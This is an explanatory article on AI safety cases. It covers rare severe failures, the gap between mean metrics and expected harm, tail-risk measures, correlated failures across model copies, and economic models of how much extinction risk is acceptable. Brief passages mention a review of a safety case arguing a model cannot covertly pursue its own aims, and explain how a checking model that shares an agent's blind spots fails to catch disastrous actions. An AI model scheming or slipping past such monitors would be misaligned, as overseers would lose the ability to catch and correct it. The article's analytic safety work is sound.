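# How to weigh rare severe failures against average performance in AI safety cases

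## What does a safety case have to settle about rare severe failures?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, military equipment and railways for decades. More recently, researchers, governments and some AI developers have adopted the method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a model can do nearly all of its work well and still, very rarely, cause a severe failure, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, with harm many orders of magnitude greater than an ordinary error causes. The people who write and review its safety case have to decide how large a chance of disaster the everyday benefit can justify. To decide that, they first need to know how bad the failure would be, how often it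 happens per task, and how many tasks the model will do.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set a goal and left the operator to show how the plant met it, because detailed design rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

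*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for an AI model would contain. The main claim in a safety case is that the system meets a safety objective. The paper's sample objective is a chance below 10^-7 (one in ten million) a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. An argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones that together imply it, for instance that the model lacks each of the abilities it would need to cause such an event. The developer supports these smaller claims with evidence such as test results, expert surveys and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The developer also has to state which version of the model, safeguards, users and time period the argument covers. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

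The developer writes the case, and a separate internal team or an outside body reviews it. The result goes to the decision-maker, which may be senior management, a board of directors or a regulator. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve the case before licensing a plant. For AI, the decisions include whether to begin a training run or deploy a model.

Safety engineers have complained that the AI literature focuses too much on the moment of deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI models with aircraft engines. Passengers can trust an engine because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues also recommend updating the safety case throughout a system's life, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. That emphasis still matters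 a good deal for severe failures, because a clean test record is very weak evidence that a failure is rare.

Even Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation, and that they can decay into paperwork. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found that problem. Developers who write their own cases also have an interest in the conclusion, which is the usual reason for bringing in outsiders. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The developer had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set a threshold before anyone could say which accident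 would prove the claim false. They chose losses above 1 billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

### From an error rate to a risk

Safety engineering defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply that definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and object to the common habit of reporting capability scores as if they were risk estimates. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which must itself be expressed in units of harm and likelihood.

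Most published scores are mean metrics, that is, averages over many tasks. If x_i is 1 when the model completes task i and 0 when it does not, then over n tasks

mean metric = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

In a benchmark's average score, a botched spreadsheet and a billion-dollar accident both count as zero. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, either failure lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

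Severity is the missing quantity: the size of the harm, h, if a given outcome occurs, in dollars or deaths or some other unit. Expected harm brings it in by multiplying each outcome's severity by its probability and adding up:

expected harm = p_1 × h_1 + p_2 × h_2 + …

Now the billion-dollar accident counts ten million times as much as a hundred-dollar mistake of equal probability.

The third quantity is exposure, the number of occasions on which a failure could happen. Suppose each task carries a chance p of a severe failure. The chance that one task passes without it is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n, so

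chance of at least one severe failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

While n × p is well below 1, the chance of disaster is approximately n × p, so ten times as many tasks make disaster about ten times as likely. When n × p reaches 1, the chance is about 63 percent. Some tasks may be more dangerous than others, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query its own probability p_i and replaces (1 − p)^n with the product of the (1 − p_i) terms.

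They also note that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. If a failure happens on average once in a billion tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. A service that handles a billion tasks a day has a 63 percent chance of encountering it on the first day.

### Two versions of an agent

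An example shows how much these measures can differ. A company can deploy only one of two versions of an AI agent, either of which would do 10 million tasks a year. Each success is worth 50 dollars, an ordinary failure earns nothing, and a severe failure costs 1 billion dollars. Version A succeeds on 97 percent of tasks and fails severely once in 10^9 tasks. Version B succeeds on 95 percent and fails severely once in 10^10.

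A scores two points higher than B on the mean metric. Its successes bring in 9.7 million × 50 dollars, or 485 million dollars a year, against 475 million for B. At 10 million tasks a year, the expected number of severe failures is 0.01 a year for A and 0.001 for B. By the exposure formula, the chance of at least one severe failure in a year is about 1 percent for A and 0.1 percent for B. Over ten years at the same volume, it is about 9.5 percent for A and 1 percent for B.

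Expected harm from severe failures is 10 million dollars a year for A (0.01 × 1 billion) and 1 million for B. Subtracting it leaves an expected value of 475 million dollars a year for A and 474 million for B. A is still ahead, but only by 1 million dollars a year, and on assumptions that no real developer could vouch for. If a severe failure cost more than about 1.11 billion dollars, B would have the higher expected value. The two would tie if A's true rate of severe failure were 10 percent higher than the estimate, and nobody measures a one-in-a-billion rate that closely.

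The expected value also doesn't show how bad the worst years are. A earns 485 million dollars in 99 years out of 100 and loses about 515 million in the other. The rare, worst outcomes in a distribution are called its tail, and the average can be good even when the tail is very bad. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training. If developers limit only the average harmfulness of a model's outputs, the model can still produce a few terrible outputs as long as very safe ones offset them.

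Their remedy is a measure from finance, conditional value at risk: the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave investors a practical way to minimise it. They wrote it for losses, where the tail lies at the high end. For results such as yearly profit the tail lies at the low end, and *Return Capping* (2025) gives this form:

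CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_x(Z) dx, with x running from 0 to α

Here Z is the year's result and α is the chosen fraction, say 0.01. VaR_x(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest result z for which the probability of doing no better than z is at least x. With α at 0.01, the formula gives the average result over the worst 1 percent of possible years.

For version A, 0.995 percent of years have a severe failure, so all of those years fall within the worst 1 percent. A's expected rate is 0.01 severe failures a year overall, so the worst 1 percent of years average one failure each. Their mean is therefore 485 − 1,000, or minus 515 million dollars. For version B, only about a tenth of the worst 1 percent of years have a severe failure. Those worst years average 0.1 failures each, and their mean is 475 − 100, or 375 million dollars.

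| Per year, money in millions of dollars | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (mean metric) | 97% | 95% |
| Income from successes | 485 | 475 |
| Chance of at least one severe failure | about 1% | about 0.1% |
| Expected harm from severe failures | 10 | 1 |
| Expected value | 475 | 474 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of years | −515 | +375 |

Value at risk, which many banks know better than conditional value at risk, can mislead a reviewer. For version A, the value at risk at 1 percent is plus 485 million dollars, the result of an ordinary year, because disaster years make up just under 1 percent of the total. A common shortcut for conditional value at risk, averaging every result at or below that threshold, fails for the same reason. It includes all the ordinary years and gives 475 million dollars. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this problem by assuming that the distribution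 of losses has no jumps. In the example, the results jump by a billion dollars at a time, so the average must cover exactly the worst 1 percent.

The other is the choice of α. Over the worst 10 percent of years, the mean is 385 million dollars for A and 465 million for B. Over the worst 0.1 percent, the means are about minus 565 million and minus 525 million. The two versions look almost alike there because both averages consist of disaster years. B does better at every fraction below 90 percent, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to nearly 900 million dollars, depending on the fraction. A developer who reports a tail figure therefore has to state what fraction of years it covers and explain that choice.

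### When the copies fail together

All of this arithmetic treats the tasks as independent, meaning that a severe failure on one task doesn't change the odds of failure on any other. That might be roughly true if ten million different people each did one task, but it is much harder to believe when copies of one model do all ten million. Every copy runs on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. Differences between tasks and randomness in the model's outputs weaken this correlation but don't eliminate it.

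*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists the problem among the standard ways in which groups of AI agents fail, and rates it worst when all the agents share a base model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect more of it. Training a leading model costs so much that a handful of models will probably underlie a great many agents. The problem has already occurred in ordinary software, when one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024.

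Correlation can make failures bunch together without changing their expected number. Suppose version A's severe failures still average one in 10^9 tasks but come in bursts of 100, because whatever sets off one copy sets off a hundred before anyone can intervene. A burst then happens in about one year in 10,000 and costs 100 billion dollars. Expected value is still 475 million dollars a year, but the chance of a year with any severe failure has dropped from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, so by that measure A now looks ten times safer than B. The mean of the worst 1 percent of years also stays at minus 515 million dollars, because those years still contain the same total loss from failures. The difference shows up only in a smaller share of the worst years. In the worst 0.01 percent, the average loss is about 1 billion dollars if failures are independent and about 99.5 billion if they come in bursts.

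Very little correlation is enough to do this. For n tasks with failure probability p and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two tasks, the variance of the yearly number of failures is n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). With ten million tasks, a ρ of one in 100,000 multiplies the variance by about 100, the same increase as the bursts produce. No test of a few thousand tasks could detect a correlation that small between events that rare. The example also favors A by assuming that 100 simultaneous disasters do exactly 100 times the harm of one. Emergency services, insurers and hospitals that can cope with one disaster may not cope with 100, and then expected harm rises as well.

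A shared flaw can also make failures in different years correlated. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that version A has a hidden defect that causes a severe failure once in 10^7 tasks, and a 99 percent chance that it has none. The average rate is again one in 10^9. Over ten years, the exposure formula predicts a 9.5 percent chance of at least one severe failure, but the true figure is about 1 percent, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the defect exists. If it does, the company can expect a severe failure about once a year until somebody withdraws the model. Running more copies or running them for more years does not average out this risk.

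Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for what averaging can and cannot remove. Take N agents whose individual errors have variance σ² and average pairwise correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same. The study gave seven language models 64 simulated trading scenarios and measured the variance in their behaviour that was not explained by the gap between price and true value. This variance was 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 in the limit of an arbitrarily large group, so pooling different models could remove only about half of it. Correlation was also higher between more capable models. The figures describe everyday trading decisions in a simulation, not severe failures, so they do not carry over to a safety case. The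 formula still applies, and ρ is presumably closer to 1 for copies of a single model than for seven different models.

For the same reason, having one model check another can be a weak defence. Suppose an agent attempts a disastrous action once in a million tasks and a checking model misses one such action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a disaster gets through once in 10^9 tasks, the same rate as version A. If the checker tends to fail in the same situations as the agent and misses half of those actions, a disaster gets through once in 2 million tasks, and the company can expect five a year.

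The evidence so far suggests that blind spots often overlap, even between different models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two different models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested the idea on software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This time AI coding agents wrote the programs, using a range of models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about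 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which suggests that changing the model or the language does not remove the common cause. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average from about 387 failures per million inputs to 131, but it would have reduced the average to less than one if the programs had failed independently.

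## What does maximising expected utility recommend?

The standard rule in economics is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The calculation looks like the expected-value comparison of versions A and B, except that each outcome enters as a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for whoever is deciding, instead of a sum of money:

expected utility = p_1 × u(x_1) + p_2 × u(x_2) + …

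Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the possible outcomes, p_1 and p_2 are their probabilities, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the best-known argument for the rule in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, whether or not that person ever does the sum:

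- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some chance of the worst is small enough that a gamble between best and worst beats the middling outcome for sure.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X after both gambles are diluted, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

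Continuity and independence are the axioms that matter most for a safety case. Continuity rules out treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad, so a reviewer who holds that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of extinction rejects continuity. Independence makes every percentage point of probability count equally, so cutting the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1 percent to zero. Most critics of expected utility theory reject independence, and some of their alternative rules give the worst outcomes more weight than probability alone would.

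Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability and severity, so rare severe failures need no extra weight. An outcome a million times as bad as another, and a millionth as likely, contributes the same amount to the total. Mean metrics neglect disasters because they leave out severity, not because they average. Under this rule, adding a penalty for catastrophe to an accident already entered at its full severity counts it twice. Applying the rule correctly, however, requires knowing how severe the accident would be.

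### Break-even severity

Choosing version A over version B brings in 10 million dollars more a year and raises the yearly chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points. If a severe failure costs h, then in expected value

A's advantage over B = 10 million − 0.009 × h

Setting this to zero gives the break-even figure of about 1.11 billion dollars.

| Cost of one severe failure | A's yearly advantage over B |
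|---|---|
| 100 million dollars | +9.1 million |
| 1 billion | +1 million |
| 10 billion | −80 million |
| 100 billion | −890 million |

Choosing B loses at most 10 million dollars a year, even if severe failures turn out to cost little, but the loss from wrongly choosing A has no such limit. A developer who is unsure how much a severe failure would cost should therefore use the mean, which can be far from the most likely figure. Suppose nine severe failures in ten would cost 500 million dollars and the tenth would cost 20 billion. The typical failure is well below break-even, but the mean is 2.45 billion, which makes B better by about 12 million dollars a year. A developer who relied on a safety case arguing that "a severe failure would probably cost about half a billion" would choose the wrong version.

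### Ruin, and the price of a life

For most people and companies, an extra thousand dollars matters less when they already have a lot. The analysis so far has ignored this by counting a dollar the same whoever loses it. Economists represent the effect with a concave utility function, which flattens as wealth grows. Concavity also makes a person averse to risk, since losing a given sum hurts more than winning it helps. In expected utility theory, this curvature fully determines a decision-maker's attitude to risk.

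Logarithmic utility is a common choice, and under it every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. With at most one billion-dollar failure a year, which of the two versions is better then depends on the company's wealth, even though the probabilities and the cost of the accident stay the same. A company with 10 billion dollars of its own still does slightly better with A, by the equivalent of about half a million dollars a year. A company with 2 billion does better with B, by about 1.5 million a year, and the switch comes at about 4.7 billion. For a company with only 600 million, which a failure would leave nearly bankrupt, B is better by about 14 million a year.

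The severity figure should also include the future earnings the company loses if it is ruined, which are easy to leave out. If it could have expected to earn 475 million dollars a year for another 20 years, closing down costs its owners 9.5 billion dollars on top of their share of the accident's cost.

Losing a billion dollars would not ruin a country, so curvature makes little difference to a government weighing A against B. The government does need to put deaths and dollars on one scale, and it usually does this with the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. US agencies routinely use about 10 million dollars or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should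 We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At 10 million dollars per death, the break-even severity for A and B is about 111 deaths. The two thresholds that Google DeepMind's outside reviewers chose, 1 billion dollars and 100 deaths, are also equal to each other at that value.

Applying this price to a disaster assumes that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one. The price is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it becomes less reliable as the risk grows. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars, which, as Jones points out, is more than a year of US output per person. People might pay that over decades, but few could pay a hundred times as much to avoid certain death. The price also leaves out what is lost only when many people die together, such as working hospitals and governments, or the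 generations who would have come later.

### How much extinction risk would be worth it?

Economists have nonetheless carried the method all the way to human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that raises living standards by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He uses a standard family of utility functions:

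u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, and γ sets how sharply the utility curve u(c) bends. The constant ū makes being alive worth more than being dead, which has a utility of zero. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility per unit of extra consumption. Jones estimates v(c) at 6 for an average American today, based on a value of about 250,000 dollars for a year of life and yearly consumption of about 40,000 dollars.

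Maximising expected utility means running the AI until v(c) reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10 / 1 = 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow 55-fold (e^4 ≈ 55). At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years, with a 33 percent cumulative risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the cumulative risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a cumulative risk of 2 percent.

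The yearly risk matters as much as the curvature. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, already below today's value of 6, so the best course is never to switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Nobody knows the risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

His second model avoids that guess by making the risk a single event and solving for the highest level worth accepting:

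| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The "infinite consumption" columns show how curvature affects the acceptable risk, though the scenario looks absurd. When γ is 2, an average American's utility is 6 a year, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver part of that gain without the risk, which halves the cut-off to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer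 the more sharply curved functions.

Longer life changes the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life, because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Giving more weight to the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. For γ = 3 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

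All of these figures depend on treating the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The model includes only each individual's chance of dying, which is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and that their view could justify lower cut-offs. He also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include growth from other sources and pauses for safety work. According to a correction posted in August 2025, a coding error had hidden cases in which some pause is optimal.

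In his 2025 paper Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

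That is a large amount to spend for a third of a percentage point, and it comes almost entirely from the value of life. A statistical life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption, so even a small cut in everyone's chance of death justifies a lot of spending. Halving either the value of life or the initial risk lowers the answer to 8.3 percent of GDP. Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying that and the other main inputs. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the runs, the right amount was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

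Two other analyses broadly agree. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for much more government spending against catastrophes, even without appealing to the distant future. Growiec and Prettner also find a case for massive spending in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In some scenarios, the person in their model would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

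### A 97 percent risk?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures than Jones, from much simpler arithmetic. He counts only people who are already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would bring everyone's yearly risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, then it raises life expectancy whenever

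(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The cut-off is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. It would fall to 33 percent if success added only 20 years of life, and to zero if success added none and made life no better. The cut-off also depends on leaving out future generations, since extinction would be a much greater loss if their lives counted. Bostrom presents the restriction to existing people as one perspective among several and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

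Bostrom's arithmetic has the same equivalence as Jones's models. He notes that the risk figure can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On this reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity so that the remaining 4 percent could live for 1,400 years would also satisfy the inequality. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, which suggests that life expectancy leaves something out.

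Curvature makes less difference here than in Jones's models, because Bostrom uses much less of it. He applies a γ of 0.26, a value from health economics, to quality-adjusted life years. Applied directly to a choice between 40 and 1,400 years, this value lowers the cut-off only from 97 to about 93 percent. A γ of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 percent. Jones's values of 2 and 3 describe how fast people tire of extra consumption, so they can't simply be carried over to extra years of life. How fast people would tire of extra centuries is unknown, because no one has lived that long.

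### Waiting, and what cannot be undone

Besides launching now or never launching, a developer can wait and learn more. Waiting has value when releasing a dangerous system may be irreversible, because a developer who holds back a safe system can still release it later. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms when the harms are partly irreversible.

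In the earlier case of a hidden defect, there is a 1 percent chance that version A will fail severely about once a year. Suppose a year-long investigation would show whether the defect exists, and the company plans to use A over the next ten years, withdrawing it after any disaster. By waiting, the company gives up a year of income, worth about 480 million dollars after allowing for the chance that A is defective, but removes a 1 percent chance of a loss of h. The delay is worthwhile if h exceeds about 48 billion dollars, or 96 billion if the investigation would detect only half of such defects.

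By this calculation, a billion-dollar accident doesn't justify a year's delay, but a pandemic would. The investigation is also worth nothing if the company would deploy A whatever the results. Bostrom likewise says that the value of safety tests depends on whether the people in charge let the results change the decision.

Waiting has permanent costs of its own, however. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. In his timing model, each year of delay costs a living person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrive, while safety work removes some fraction of the remaining risk. It is best to launch once that risk has fallen to

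(m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + r)

where m_0 is today's yearly death rate (0.025), m_1 the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007) and r the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that means waiting about eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. With no safety progress at all, a 50 percent risk goes from "launch as soon as possible" to "never" on the strength of that discount rate alone.

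*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier timing model, found that the rational level of acceptable risk for humanity as a whole was on the order of a few percent. Binder added that selfish actors who want to survive should be willing to take riskier gambles.

Bostrom also models a developer who must learn the risk from tests. The risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to let the results determine the launch date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore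 favours a short pause at that stage over a long one beforehand. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban.

### When one group gains and another bears the risk

Expected utility, applied to a society, adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. But the $10 million a year from choosing A goes to the developer and its customers, while the extra risk of disaster may fall on people who have never used the product.

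The developer's own incentives make this worse, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and so has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the value of its assets. Suppose a severe failure would do 100 billion dollars of damage and the company has 1 billion to lose. The extra 0.9 percentage points of risk cost society an expected 900 million dollars a year but cost the company only 9 million, so the company gains by choosing A.

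Cost-benefit analysis has a traditional answer to this objection. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If a severe failure would kill 1,000 people at random in a country of 300 million, choosing A over B raises each person's yearly chance of dying by about 3 in 100 million. Valuing a life at 10 million dollars, each person would want about 30 cents in compensation. That totals 90 million dollars, but the company has only 10 million extra to pay it with. If a failure would kill 100 people instead, the total is 9 million, so the company could pay everyone 3 cents and keep a million.

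But the traditional test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. Actual compensation would have to come before the disaster, as hazard pay does, because the dead can't be compensated and extinction would leave nobody else to compensate. Paying in advance would also bring the arrangement closer to consent. The 10 million dollar figure relies on consent because it is meant to reflect risks that people would accept for money, but the bystanders to an AI deployment have usually been offered neither money nor a choice.

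The acceptable level of risk also varies between people. In Jones's models, people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk than the rich. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and giving extra weight to the worst off would bring his best launch date forward. This complicates the argument from consent, because a delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. Still, neither author shows that the people who would accept the most risk are the ones making the decision. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If they are, a founder could sincerely accept a one-in-three chance of extinction on behalf of a public whose own limit would be 2 percent.

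Jones is almost certain that, without intervention, the outcome will be worse than one that everybody would prefer. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he describes the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company keeps racing because it reasons that the race will go on regardless and that it may be more careful than its rivals. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the proceeds on safety research. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but observes that he never specifies who would do the spending. One natural reading is that each national government would pay on behalf of its own citizens. A government that counted only its own citizens' lives would then spend too little, because reducing extinction risk protects people everywhere.

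## Can it be rational to give the worst outcomes extra weight?

For a government or a very rich company, expected utility theory narrowly favours version A over version B. Many people would choose B anyway, because they think a 1 percent chance of disaster deserves more than 1 percent of the weight. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether those people are making a mistake.

### The Allais choices

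The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against expected utility theory in 1953. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, describe two separate choices, which are easiest to compare as payouts, in dollars, on one ticket drawn from a hundred:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
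| Second choice, safer | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice, and many of them take the chance of 5 million in the second. Both answers look sensible, but no set of utilities is consistent with both. Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same under either option, so only the other 11 can make a difference, and those 11 pay the same in the second choice as in the first. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the safe option in one choice must also prefer it in the other.

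A defender of expected utility can call the common pattern irrational or redescribe the outcomes to include regret. Someone who draws the one bad ticket in the first choice gets nothing and also knows they gave up a certain million, which may be worse than just getting nothing. A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists these two replies and a third, giving up the theory. Redescription helps less with a safety case than with a lottery, because the regret is felt by the person who chose, and the people an AI system kills are no worse off because a safer version was available.

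### Why curved utility is not enough

In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes only from the curve of the utility function. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this curve cannot plausibly explain caution over modest stakes, because even slight caution about small gambles would imply absurd caution about large ones.

The proof is easy to follow with a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague over lunch: an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 200. The colleague refused. Suppose he would refuse at any level of wealth. Then the next 200 dollars add no more to his utility than the last 100 did, so each of them is worth at most half as much. He would also refuse when 200 dollars richer, so the value of a dollar halves again over the following 200, and so on. By the time he is 2,000 dollars richer, as Thoma (2019), in *Risk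 Aversion and the Long Run*, works out, an extra dollar adds at most 0.2 percent of what it added at the start. All the money he could ever win comes to

200 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 200

dollars at the starting rate. He would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 200 dollars or winning a trillion.

The same thing happens if a government tries to justify version B by curvature alone. With 5 trillion dollars, it would need a γ of about 1,000 to prefer B. Jones used values between 1 and 3 in his extinction models, and a γ of 1,000 would rule out nearly every large public project. A government that wants to be more cautious than expected value implies needs some other reason.

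### Weighting outcomes by rank

The economist John Quiggin proposed an alternative in 1982. In his rank-dependent utility theory, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a formally equivalent theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in her 2013 book. Most theories of this kind aim to describe how people choose, including how they weight small probabilities in experiments. Buchak makes the stronger claim that choosing this way can be rational.

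For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The decision-maker counts the worse outcome in full, as a floor, and then adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of p. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the improvement counts for less, and the worse outcome for correspondingly more. With three or more outcomes, each further step up is weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

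Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². A person with this function values a gamble as though they would play it twice and keep the worse result. Buchak assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to receiving nothing, 1 million dollars and 5 million dollars. With these utilities, the function produces the common pattern of Allais choices. In the first choice, the sure million scores 1 and the risky option scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the person prefers the sure million. In the second, the chance of 1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the chance of 5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so the person prefers the riskier option.

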